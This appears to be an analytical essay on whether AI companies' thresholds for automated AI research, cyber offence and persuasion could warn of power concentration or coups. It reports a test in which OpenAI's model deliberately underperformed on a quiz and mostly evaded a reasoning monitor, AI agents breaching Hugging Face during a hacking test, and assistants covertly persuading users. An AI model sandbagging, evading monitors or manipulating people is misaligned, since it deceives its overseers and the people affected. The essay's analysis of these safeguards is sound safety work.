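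The current wording, in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), is harder to satisfy. Progress must be double the rate expected without AI's help and also double the fastest rate Anthropic has sustained without it, over at least three model generations. Suppose Anthropic would expect 9x a year without AI but had once sustained 12x. Version 3.1 would then require 81x and version 3.4 would require 144x. The new version also requires that the trend "seems likely to lead" to even greater acceleration, whereas version 3.1 required only that it could. These changes should prevent false alarms after an unusually good year, but they delay the warning.

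### Whether Anthropic has crossed it

Tests of individual models can no longer settle whether those models can automate research. In June 2026, METR (2026) ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not find an upper limit to the model's abilities. METR still thought that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, partly because, on a more open-ended task, it misjudged which results and information mattered.

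Staff surveys also have problems. Anthropic used one in its February 2026 Risk Report, a regular assessment of the dangers its models pose. METR (2026) found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one, and recommended a bigger sample and more detailed answer options. Later evidence about the model persuaded METR to accept the report's reassuring conclusion about automated research, which it would probably have rejected on the original evidence alone.

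The August 2026 Risk Report relied more on the overall pace of research. Anthropic again rated the risk from automated research as low, but with noticeably less conviction, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), because models had reached the ceiling of the best task-based tests. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that Claude, Anthropic's family of models, was writing a "large majority" of the code the company adopted. Benzinga adds that the company publicly credited AI with a considerable speed-up in its research, though less than a doubling.

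Anthropic was less certain in the private version of the report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company's central estimate in that version was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also said it was plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR, which had access to the private version, calculated from its figures that one indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thinks it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Zinner reports that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking that they had not.

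In a longer investigation, METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though a multiple near 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them.

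Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR estimated the speed-up at a factor of 1.9 on an index that combines benchmark results. The 95% confidence interval was 1.5 to 2.8, and other reasonable analyses of the data gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI caused most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%.

These figures don't clearly satisfy the doubling test. If the rate has risen from 1 to 1.9 and AI accounts for 80% of the rise, other causes would have raised it to about 1.18 without AI. The observed rate is then only about 1.6 times what Anthropic would have seen without AI's help. This is a rough calculation, and METR's period of comparison may not match the one that Anthropic uses. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, read the same investigation and thought that the threshold had already been crossed, as Mowshowitz (2026),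 in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its own successors.)

Outsiders can't resolve the disagreement, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives Anthropic's reason, which is that the information could help other developers move faster. That is a fair reason, but the removal leaves the public dependent on the company, and on evaluators the company admits, to judge how fast it is pulling ahead.

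Zinner compares successive versions of the prospectus for Anthropic's stock-market listing and shows that the company's position changed within about two weeks. On 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. A week later, it added that this had already happened and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, it said it had met the threshold.

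Anthropic based that decision on expectations, which the policy allows. The day before, it said that Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, probably did not meet the threshold and did not seem close to replacing the research staff. Acting on expectations makes sense for a warning, because benchmark results show a faster trend only after the research behind them is finished. However, Anthropic has not said which models it expects to cause the acceleration, how large it expects the acceleration to be, or when it expects it to happen.

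On 19 November, the day Anthropic's shares were due to start trading, the Swedish news article *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (Techkoll, 2026) relayed a Financial Times report that the company had activated part of its Responsible Scaling Policy. That part is almost certainly the automated-research threshold. The day before, the campaign group Future of Life Institute had published a statement condemning Anthropic's pursuit of AI that can build itself and calling for limits on the company's political influence.

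Crossing the threshold doesn't oblige Anthropic to pause. GovAI explains that the company commits to pursuing the relevant goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, and Anthropic describes these as public goals, not hard commitments. They include ambitious security research, stronger tests for misalignment, and what Anthropic calls an "eyes on everything" state, in which it logs all critical AI development and uses AI to search the logs for suspicious behaviour by people or models. These logs could partly replace the human witnesses whom automation removes, provided someone independent of the company's leaders can read them. Anthropic includes tighter controls on its own insiders only in its recommendations for the whole industry.

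### How OpenAI and Google DeepMind set the level

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 has two levels for AI self-improvement. A model reaches High if it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them a capable mid-career research engineer would have in 2024. It reaches Critical if it can act as a superhuman research scientist, or if it lets OpenAI make a generational improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and sustain that pace for several months.

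The High level measures help to individual researchers, a reading Anthropic rejected for its own test, and is probably easier to reach than a doubled rate of progress. Critical requires much more than a doubling. A developer working at three times its 2024 speed would still fall short of it. OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra High for self-improvement in November 2026, so OpenAI's next warning on this track may not come until research is moving extremely fast.

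The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's framework has one level for AI that has substantially accelerated AI progress compared with historical rates. Google DeepMind does not put a number on "substantially", so this level leaves more to judgement than Anthropic's doubling does. Another level covers AI that can fully automate the work of any Google team focused on improving AI, at roughly comparable cost. This resembles Anthropic's replacement test, except that Anthropic accepts AI labour that costs up to five times as much. Google DeepMind also extended its safety reviews for these levels to large-scale internal deployment, which matters because a model that does research can change the balance of power without being released to the public.

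All three companies compare their present research with their own past or their own staff, and none of their thresholds includes a comparison with rivals.

### What a research threshold catches

A threshold based on the rate of progress can detect the early stage of a runaway lead. Suppose two developers are level, and one doubles its pace while the other's stays the same. After a year, the faster developer is ahead by a year of progress at the old rate. If its pace doubles again in the second year, it finishes that year with six years of progress against the other's two. Anthropic requires that the trend seem likely to lead to further acceleration, which fits this pattern, so its threshold can be met while the lead is still fairly small. A score on a fixed set of tasks could not reveal the lead this early, especially after models have reached the top of the scale.

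The threshold would also trigger if every developer doubled its pace at the same time. The gaps between developers would stay the same in months, but each would matter more, because a company three months ahead would be ahead by what used to be six months of progress. An alarm would still be reasonable in that case, but it wouldn't show whether one company was pulling away from the others.

METR's data are ambiguous on this point. The speed-up was 1.9 for Anthropic's models alone and 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. The difference could suggest that Anthropic is pulling away, but METR says that Anthropic's earlier figures may instead have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

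Part of the acceleration is invisible to outsiders. Mowshowitz says that the public models alone are consistent with a single jump and no lasting change in pace, but that newer internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9. Anthropic had disclosed in August that it had an unreleased model more capable than Mythos 5 (SiliconANGLE, 2026). A rival or regulator who tracked only released models would have underestimated how capable Anthropic's models were and how fast they were improving.

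Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes a partial remedy. It gives figures on how much of the company's AI research is done by AI, how well the company oversees its AI agents, and how it divides its computing power. Anthropic also plans to give outside evaluators access comparable to that of its internal risk teams. If several developers published the same figures, outsiders could compare them and get some idea of who was ahead, which no company's threshold currently lets them do.

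The condition about causes is less helpful for power concentration. If a company doubled its rate of progress by buying far more chips, it would not meet Anthropic's test, because automation would not be the reason, yet its rivals would be just as far behind. Anthropic has a good reason for the condition, since acceleration caused by AI can feed on itself, while acceleration caused by spending ends when the money runs out. But a temporary lead can last long enough for somebody to use it to concentrate power.

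Safeguards for automated research can also widen the gap they respond to. According to *Behold Mythos!*, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5, it made the model less effective at helping to build highly capable AI and did not notify users when this happened. Anthropic later changed the restriction. Such a safeguard may slow reckless developers, but if the company keeps the full ability for its own researchers, the safeguard also slows everyone who might catch up.

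### What it misses

The replacement test comes close to measuring a leader's dependence on staff, but it is met only when AI can replace all of them. A secret project might need only twenty people. Suppose each of those researchers costs $1 million a year and AI substitutes cost ten times as much. The AI labour would fail Anthropic's cost test, but the project would cost $200 million a year, which a frontier developer can afford. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic had $131 billion on hand when it filed for its listing. An executive who wanted secrecy would pay more than the market rate, so the human check on that project could disappear long before AI could replace the whole research staff at a competitive price.

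The share of code that AI writes is a poor measure of whether people can still act as a check on a company's projects. Claude writes more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merges, as Tom's Hardware reports, but people at the company still choose many of the projects and can object to them. The check depends on whether anyone who understands the work can say no, and someone might still be able to even if AI wrote 99% of the code.

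The test covers ministries and armies even less. An AI system can process benefit claims, select people for tax audits or fly a drone without being any good at AI research. A government could automate much of its staff's work with AI that has been on sale for years, without any change in the pace of AI research. Anthropic's separate threshold for sabotage does consider AI in government, but it concerns damage done by the AI itself.

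Anthropic could reply that its threshold will probably trigger first. If automated research speeds up everything else, a warning about research is also an early warning about robot soldiers and automated officials. Forethought gives some support to this, since it thinks many dangerous capabilities could arrive at around the same time once AI automates AI research. But institutions adopt technology more slowly than laboratories invent it. A ministry has to buy the systems, change its procedures and deal with unions and courts, so the dangerous moment could come years after the only warning. Governments can also start automating before the warning, using the models they already have.

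Measurements of research speed cannot show whose orders AI workers follow. Two armies could buy equally capable robots, one set trained to refuse illegal orders and the other to obey the president even when the orders are illegal. Both sets would score the same on every test of ability, and their developers could have improved their models at the same pace. Within AI companies, authority over automated researchers also depends on decisions about ownership and management. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing as letting its founders largely run the company indefinitely through a special class of shares. If AI replaced the research staff, the founders' legal powers would stay the same, but far fewer people could refuse their instructions.

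## Offensive cyber capability as a warning sign

Leaders who have replaced their own staff with AI still have to overcome everyone outside their organisation. Hacking is one way to do this, because the electricity grid, banks, army logistics and government communications all depend on computers. Testers can also measure hacking ability better than any other candidate warning sign, so if capability thresholds can warn of power concentration at all, a threshold for hacking should be able to.

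### How hacking could help a group take power

A group could cut off electricity, payments or mobile networks in a capital city for a few hours, which would make it harder for opponents to organise while the group moved against parliament. A leader already in office could secretly cause the same outage, blame a foreign enemy and claim emergency powers.

Military systems are a second target. The group might succeed without controlling any weapons if it can stop loyal units from receiving orders or fuel, since Forethought's historical cases suggest that a small force can win when the rest of the army doesn't intervene. Taking over automated weapons would go further, but it requires an army that already relies on them.

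Official communications may matter most. During a coup, many officers and officials wait to see who is winning before taking a side. A group that controlled the government's channels could send false orders, block real ones, or falsely announce that resistance had ended.

### Why hacking ability is easy to measure

Testers can come close to a decisive experiment for hacking by letting a model attack a copy of real software on an isolated machine, whereas the decisive experiment for biological weapons would be unethical. They often hide a secret string of text on the target, which the model can retrieve only if the attack works. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes one such test with 869 challenges. Another test gives partial credit for up to 16 steps toward full control of the target, each of which a program can check.

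OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets two thresholds for hacking. A model reaches the High level if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". It could do so by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or by automating the work of finding and exploiting useful flaws. At this level, familiar kinds of attack become easy to carry out in large numbers.

A model can reach the Critical level in two ways. The first is to find zero-day flaws of every severity in "many hardened real-world critical systems" and build working attacks on them, all without human help. A zero-day is a flaw that the software's makers don't know about and so haven't fixed, and a hardened system is a heavily defended one. The second is to plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a broad goal. OpenAI explains that such a model could lead to catastrophe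 from "unilateral actors, hacking military or industrial systems, or OpenAI infrastructure", which comes close to describing a tool for seizing power.

Good tests still depend on the model trying its best. When OpenAI instructed Astra to do badly on a quiz about dangerous knowledge and hide this, a monitor that read the model's reasoning detected it on fewer than 11% of the questions Astra deliberately got wrong. The same monitor caught the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, nearly every time. An executive who wanted a low score could give Astra the same instruction.

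### The Astra determination

The Astra case began when OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a hacking test in the summer of 2026. Astra was not involved, but OpenAI paused some training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks while it strengthened its defences.

On the evening of 6 August, OpenAI concluded from early tests and expert opinion that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra. It announced this the next day without waiting for proof, much as Karnofsky's proposed buffer would require. It moved tests into isolated environments, restricted the model's access to networks and tools, and added encryption to protect the weights. It also began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent and paused any internal work on the model that did not yet meet the new requirements. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights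 AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested this might be the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model because of its hacking ability.

During the pause, OpenAI kept training on a smaller scale under stricter controls. On 18 August it said that its largest planned run was still on hold, and it restarted that run on 28 August.

OpenAI tried to determine whether Astra had reached the Critical level. Astra got a perfect score on a public test of 41 known flaws, but the result was suspect because the model had probably seen some of them in training. In one case, it failed to exploit the flaw it was given and got in through another it had memorized. OpenAI therefore built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become public between June and August. Astra did much better on it than Sol, and found and exploited two previously unknown flaws during the test.

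The strongest evidence came from laboratory attacks on widely used software. OpenAI's experts supervised but could not give Astra hints. Astra broke out of a web browser's protections after 29 hours. The experts then realised that this version lacked some of the usual defences, and adapting the attack to the official release took another 12 hours. Astra also went from an ordinary user account to full control of a hardened operating system in less than 12 hours. On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed that Astra met the Critical threshold.

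Results from an outside tester, the security company Irregular, fit that decision less well. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges in real software and hardware, compared with 34 for Sol, but it failed against fully hardened targets and solved none of the seven hardest challenges. OpenAI was probably still right, because its own experts had watched Astra defeat the official release of a browser, and a test can only establish a minimum for what a model can do. But the case shows that even the most measurable threshold leaves room for judgement about which targets count as "hardened" and how many count as "many".

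According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra was the most capable model the company had deployed broadly when it came out on 3 September. OpenAI had decided that its safeguards, such as training the model to refuse harmful requests and monitoring its use, reduced the danger enough. At first it offered the most advanced hacking functions only to a small group of testers, and it planned to extend them to more defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI sees defensive cybersecurity sales as a critical source of revenue. OpenAI therefore chooses who gets the strongest version and makes money from some of those users.

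OpenAI designed its safeguards against malicious users and models that take harmful actions on their own. The catastrophes it planned for were a self-spreading attack on widely used software, disruption of critical infrastructure, and a financial system breach costing billions of dollars. It also considered trusted users who exceed their permissions. But its published scenarios don't include a chief executive or government using the model at full strength to take power, even though OpenAI cites lone actors and military systems in its reasons for having a Critical level.

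### Claude Mythos and Project Glasswing

Anthropic had faced a similar decision in April 2026. It had trained Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that, according to *Project Glasswing* (2026), could outdo "all but the most skilled humans" at finding and exploiting software flaws. Within weeks, the model had found thousands of serious, previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had survived for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another was in a line of code that automated tools had tested five million times without catching it. These are Anthropic's own claims, but the software's makers have fixed both flaws.

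Anthropic cited no capability threshold when it announced the model, and its current policy has none for hacking. It decided against a general release and set up Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations access for defensive work. Eleven joined Anthropic as launch partners, including Microsoft, Google, Apple, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 others that build or maintain important software also got access. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use of the model.

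By June, the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). After working with the partners, the security industry and the US government, Anthropic extended the project to about 150 more organisations. In October it opened a three-level access programme through which security professionals can apply to use its most capable models with fewer restrictions.

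Anthropic reasoned that rivals, and eventually people with bad intentions, would soon have models as good as this one. If defenders got the ability first, they could repair the most important software before attackers could exploit it.

The main objection is that a private company decided who could hold a strategic capability. Anthropic chose which software was important enough to protect first, which organisations it could trust, and how long everyone else would wait. A bank or a foreign government that it left out had no obvious authority to appeal to. If a country needs a model like Mythos to defend its networks, part of its national security depends on the judgement of a company abroad. This would be a problem even if Anthropic made every choice well, because the next company in the same position might choose differently.

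In Anthropic's defence, somebody had to decide who could use the model, and the simplest alternatives were worse. Releasing it to everyone would have given it to criminals before anyone had fixed the flaws. Keeping it inside the company would have made access even more exclusive than Project Glasswing did. But the partners use the model through Anthropic's service or those of large cloud providers and have no copy of their own, so Anthropic can presumably withdraw their access.

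Anthropic has suggested that an independent body, with members from government and industry, might eventually be better suited to this work. Giving the work to such a body could address part of the objection. But in the same announcement, Anthropic argues that the United States and its allies must keep "a decisive lead in AI technology". A lead shared by several democracies is much less worrying than one held by a single company, but it could still become dangerous if one government took control of it.

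### The December 2026 cryptography statement

On 2 December 2026, the US National Security Agency (NSA) and two other government cybersecurity offices said American AI companies had disclosed discoveries that affect the security of some cryptography in use. Cryptography is the mathematics that keeps messages private and lets computers check who sent them. The agencies did not see an "immediate and widespread threat".

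Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement, published by Anthropic (2026), that each had separately found weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses have always existed in the underlying mathematics. They don't affect the newer US "post-quantum" standards, which use different mathematics and are meant to withstand future quantum computers. The companies had promptly told the government, restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models. They did not publish their methods or say exactly when they found the weaknesses. Both will move their own systems to the newer standards by the first half of 2027, a change they had expected to take several years.

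A weakness in the mathematics behind widely used encryption takes much longer to deal with than a flaw in a program, because everyone who relies on it has to switch to something else, whereas a program's maker can usually send one repair to every user. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, report that an order signed in June gave US agencies until 2035 to finish switching, with deadlines of 2030 and 2031 for their most important systems. The government has since pressed for faster progress. Switching also can't protect messages that have already been recorded, and the NSA says that adversaries are collecting encrypted information now to read later.

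The companies are withholding details that determine how useful the discoveries would be for taking power. In general, a group that could break widely used cryptography might read its opponents' private messages or forge approvals that computers accept as official. It would have a strong reason to keep the ability secret, since its targets would switch to something safer once they knew.

*Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026), a critique published the day before the joint statement, objects to how few people know what is wrong. The government had not named the affected methods, and Soghoian believes the experts who know them have promised to keep them secret. The most useful technical information was coming from the NSA, which protects American systems but also breaks other people's codes. Soghoian asks whether the NSA already knew about the weaknesses, though only people with access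 to classified information could say. Soghoian wants people outside the intelligence agencies to take part in decisions about whether to keep such weaknesses secret.

There is a good case for some secrecy, because publishing the methods could help attackers before anyone had time to switch. That two companies made discoveries separately also suggests that others could too, so neither may have had much of a lead. But for some unknown period, a few people at each company knew something that almost nobody else did. The public was unlikely to learn about it through a capability threshold, because Astra had already reached OpenAI's highest hacking level and Anthropic had no such level. The public found out because the companies told the government, which then made an announcement.

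### Could a holder control a state?

Running a country takes much more than the ability to break into computers. An attacker also needs people or machines that will follow orders after the attack. A blackout weakens a government without giving the attacker control. Engineers can restart the grid, ministers can meet in person, and soldiers who distrust a message can ask their commander.

An attack on a whole state would also need several operations to succeed at about the same time. In Irregular's test of long, multi-step attacks, Astra succeeded in 59% of attempts on average. If a plan needed five such attacks and their outcomes were independent, it would work only about 7% of the time (0.59⁵). The real odds could be higher, since a group could break into its targets months in advance and wait. They could also be lower, because armies don't run their most sensitive systems on ordinary browsers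 and a single failed attempt might alert the victim.

The result also depends on who does the hacking. A software executive with no soldiers would have to do almost everything by computer, which seems very hard with a model at Astra's level. A general or a president already commands people who follow orders, and may need hacking only to cut off a rival ministry's communications for an afternoon. The model would get the same rating in both cases, even though it could be nearly useless to the executive and decisive for the president.

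Crossing the Critical level therefore means that a holder with other sources of power might be able to remove an obstacle that used to stop them, but it doesn't mean that a holder could control a state.

### What changes when defenders get the capability first

Suppose an important system has 100 serious flaws and a new model can find 80 of them. If attackers get the model first, they have 80 flaws to exploit. If defenders get it first and fix 90% of what they find, they remove 72 flaws, and attackers who later use the same model find only 8. The defenders' head start has a lasting benefit because those 72 flaws stay fixed after everyone has the model.

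Eight flaws may still be enough, since an attacker needs only one that gives useful access. But having fewer flaws to exploit would make it harder to hit many targets at once, which a seizure of power would probably require. The repairs also benefit everyone who uses the software, including courts, newspapers and opposition parties that never had access to the model.

Suppose one group has a better model that can find 95 of the original 100 flaws, including all those the older model could find. Of these, 23 are still unfixed: 8 that defenders knew about and 15 that they didn't. Fixing flaws with the older model has reduced the group's advantage but not removed it. Defenders would need a new head start with every generation of models, but the company that trains a model always has access to it first.

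Some systems would get little of the benefit. Project Glasswing's partners maintain software that millions of people use, but a ministry's own messaging system or an army's command software may have flaws that no outsider has permission to look for. To find them, the owner would need access to a strong model or would have to trust someone who had it.

It is also hard to say who counts as a defender. A security agency that uses a model to find flaws in its country's networks could use the same findings to break into them. This matters little when the feared attacker is a criminal or a foreign state. But if the danger is a president who plans to stay in power illegally, giving the president's agencies exclusive early access would help the attacker. To guard against power concentration, defenders have to include bodies that the likely plotter doesn't control, such as the legislature, the courts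 and independent companies.

If only one side has the capability, secrecy is itself an advantage, because opponents can't fix flaws they don't know about and may not realise they need to try. However, opponents can sometimes protect themselves without having the capability. For example, organisations can switch to the newer cryptographic standards without knowing what Anthropic and OpenAI found, as long as they believe the warning.

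### False alarms and misses

A false alarm would resemble world A, where a model crosses the threshold but rivals have models just as good. The alarm would be even weaker evidence of power concentration if independent defenders had already used those models to repair the main systems. Astra was a partial example, because Anthropic's partners had been using Mythos Preview for about five months by the time OpenAI rated Astra Critical. The danger from criminals and from the model itself justified the alarm, but it was little evidence of whether OpenAI had gained power over anyone.

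False alarms do harm if the response makes it harder for people to defend themselves. OpenAI expected Astra's safeguards to interrupt some legitimate security work at launch. A few weeks of extra checks may be justified, but long restrictions could leave independent defenders with weak models while a small group kept the strong one.

OpenAI's thresholds could miss a dangerous model well below the Critical level. The people who stand in an aspiring autocrat's way often have poor security. An opposition party's email or a journalist's phone is usually easier to break into than a hardened critical system, and a leader could blackmail twenty judges without attacking thousands of targets. A model below both of OpenAI's levels might be enough, especially if the leader also had police files and a cooperative telephone company.

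The Critical level gives only one warning, so it could also miss a risk that arises long afterward. A new chief executive could later cut off the defenders' access and keep a much better model for a few allies without triggering a second warning.

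## Persuasion as a warning sign

Until machines can do the work of soldiers and officials, a group that wants power needs many people to cooperate with it, or at least not to resist. Hacking can disable the group's opponents, but it doesn't win supporters. Forethought therefore counts persuasion among the abilities that could enable a coup.

### Voters, allies and bystanders

The most obvious use of persuasion is to win elections. If a vote would otherwise split 51 to 49, persuading slightly more than one voter in a hundred to switch from the leading side would reverse the result. A leader who gained office this way would hold it legally, and could then use it to weaken the courts and the press.

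Recruiting allies is a different task because a plotter must persuade a few particular people, such as a general, a police chief and a judge, and each of them has a lot to lose by joining a plot that fails. This kind of persuasion matters most before leaders can replace their staff with AI.

Persuasion can also convince people that resistance is useless without making them like the new ruler. Suppose 1,000 officers all oppose a coup, but each will resist only if at least 300 others do. If they all believe that only 100 will resist, none of them will. A group might create that belief by sending each officer convincing reports that others have surrendered. Most persuasion experiments measure people's agreement with a policy before and after a conversation. They would not detect this effect, because the officers' opinion of the coup never changes.

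### How OpenAI dropped persuasion

The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracked persuasion as one of four categories. OpenAI (2023) graded models by the level of human persuasiveness they could provide at almost no cost. A Low model was about as persuasive as a low-quality article, and a Medium model matched an ordinary newspaper opinion piece or a conversation with a typical person. A High model matched a "country-wide change agent" and could dramatically affect elections. A Critical model could convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest, which OpenAI said would make it "a powerful weapon for controlling nation-states". OpenAI promised not to deploy a model that was still High after safeguards, or keep developing one that was still Critical.

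These levels addressed political power more directly than most thresholds, but the High level was very hard to test. A national change agent, presumably someone like the leader of a mass movement, gets much of their influence from followers, reputation and timing. A model in a chat window has none of these, so it is unclear what test result would show that it was just as persuasive.

In April 2025, OpenAI removed the persuasion category and did not make persuasion a research category either, although it said it would continue to study how persuasive its models are. It pointed to its own rules on political use and argued that many of the problems need "solutions at a systemic or societal level". One example was labelling digital content with its origin, which OpenAI supported through an industry body and state legislation. OpenAI also said that persuasion risks did not fit its criteria, which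 centre on a specific definition of severe harm. A model that could decide elections, like a bloodless coup, might fall outside that definition.

*OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) collected reactions from outside the company. Oren Etzioni, who founded an organisation that fights AI-manipulated content, called the change a mistake given how persuasive models were becoming. Courtney Radsch of the Brookings Institution thought it ignored context, since persuasion may be far more dangerous to children or to people in authoritarian states. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology worried about companies downgrading a risk just as their models approached it. But an anonymous safety researcher found the change reasonable, because persuasion is hard to evaluate before release and its dangers are less clear-cut than those of weapons or hacking.

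Mowshowitz objected that society could not cope with a model at the old Critical level. He also questioned whether the harm could be reversed, since people the model has persuaded may not want to reverse it. Such a model could even persuade them that it was not especially persuasive.

OpenAI's 2026 Frontier Governance Framework covers persuasion again, under the heading of harmful manipulation, which includes election interference. The framework sets three capability tiers for each of the other risks but none for manipulation, because OpenAI thinks monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand. Monitoring makes sense for propaganda campaigns run by customers, who leave traces in the company's logs. It would be much less useful if the company's own leaders ran the campaign, because they also control the monitoring.

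### Google DeepMind's threshold for manipulation

Google DeepMind (2025) moved in the opposite direction and added a threshold for harmful manipulation in September 2025. The current wording is in version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published in April. A model reaches the threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" by interacting with people in specified high-stakes situations, and if this is reasonably likely to add to expected harm on a severe scale compared with a world without generative AI. Google calls the threshold exploratory and expects it may change substantially.

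The safeguards would do little about power concentration. Google requires measures against misuse before it offers such a model to outsiders, but not before it uses the model internally. It considers background checks and access restrictions sufficient against misuse by insiders. When it judges the remaining risk, it may also count a small, private deployment as safer than a public one. That is probably right for fraud, but a persuasive model available only to a president's staff would also count as small and private, even though it could help concentrate power.

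Google recommends only moderate security for the model weights, partly because it thinks society can defend itself against large-scale manipulation. Those defences presumably include a free press and rival parties, which an aspiring autocrat would try to weaken first.

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company's researchers test for manipulation. They ran nine studies with 10,101 people in the United States, Britain and India. Participants discussed public policy, finance or health with a model that had a hidden goal, while a control group read one-sided information cards. Some models had instructions to use manipulative techniques, and others had only the goal. The researchers then measured changes in belief and asked participants to commit to an action and to commit some money.

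The model could change beliefs and behaviour, but the results differed between subjects and countries. A single global score would hide these differences, and a model that looked harmless in one country might be harmful in another.

### AI against debate champions and canvassers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough comparison of AI with skilled human persuaders. Its four experiments involved 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it for about 14 minutes with an AI model or a human, without being told which, and rated it again. A control group chatted about something unrelated.

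The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. There were also 19 professional canvassers, who had typically held about 10,000 conversations over their careers.

| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion against control (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
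|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching let debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have said at any point in their old conversations. Their results improved by about one point, which could be due to chance.

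The fourth experiment measured behaviour. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to a model or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. The canvassers increased the average donation by about 7p, and the model by about 21p.

The models' advantage came mostly from how much they wrote. Their replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited a model to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. Persuasion rose with the number of checkable claims in a conversation, whether or not the claims were true. Participants were very bad at noticing false ones.

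Someone who controls such a model therefore has something like a huge staff of fast, well-briefed advocates. That could help in a campaign conducted by text message. It may help much less in a private meeting with a general, where typing speed gives no advantage and the general may trust an old friend more than a stranger who cites many facts. The experiment with coached debaters also suggests that a human recruiter wouldn't gain much from practising with the AI beforehand.

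When the researchers recontacted participants from the first three experiments five to ten months later, the models' persuasive effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. This weakens Mowshowitz's worry about irreversible persuasion, at least for current models and single conversations.

### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

Most experiments pay people to have a political conversation. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, studied people using a chatbot for their own purposes. They built a general-purpose assistant and recruited registered voters from three American states. After participants had used the assistant for four weeks, they randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups.

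For the next eight weeks, one group's assistant covertly argued against each user's view on universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. The other two groups had an ordinary assistant, and at the end, one of them also had a single conversation with a chatbot that argued openly against their view.

The covert campaign moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for the open conversation. If participants had been voting on a basic income of $1,500 a month, these effects would have shifted the vote by about 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively. The 1-point estimate is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.6 to 3.7 points.

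The effect was small partly because the subject rarely came up. After five weeks, only a third of the covert group had encountered it, even though the researchers had chosen a topic that touches on jobs and money. The researchers then added an economics story to every user's daily news summary and suggested economic topics on the home page. By the end of the eight weeks, 60% had encountered it.

Rarity was only part of the explanation, because the covert arguments were also weak when they did reach people. Participants whose earlier conversations offered the most openings received more than twice as many persuasive messages as those with the fewest, but their views moved no further. The covert mentions were brief, typically 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 when the persuasion was open. Even so, some users noticed, and the covert group rated the assistant as slightly more biased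 and was less willing to keep using it.

A determined company might achieve larger effects. The researchers changed only the assistant's instructions and kept them restrained, whereas a company could train a model to be more persuasive. But the researchers chose an issue on which many Americans have no firm view, and they expect smaller effects in a heated election.

### Who runs the channel

A persuasion test can greatly overstate a model's influence in ordinary use. Velez and colleagues tested the two models behind their assistant in a separate survey experiment, where a single open conversation moved opinion by 0.56 and 0.82 standard deviations, 16 and 24 times the effect of the covert campaign. A developer that tested the models in the usual way would measure these larger effects, regardless of how much the models influenced people after release.

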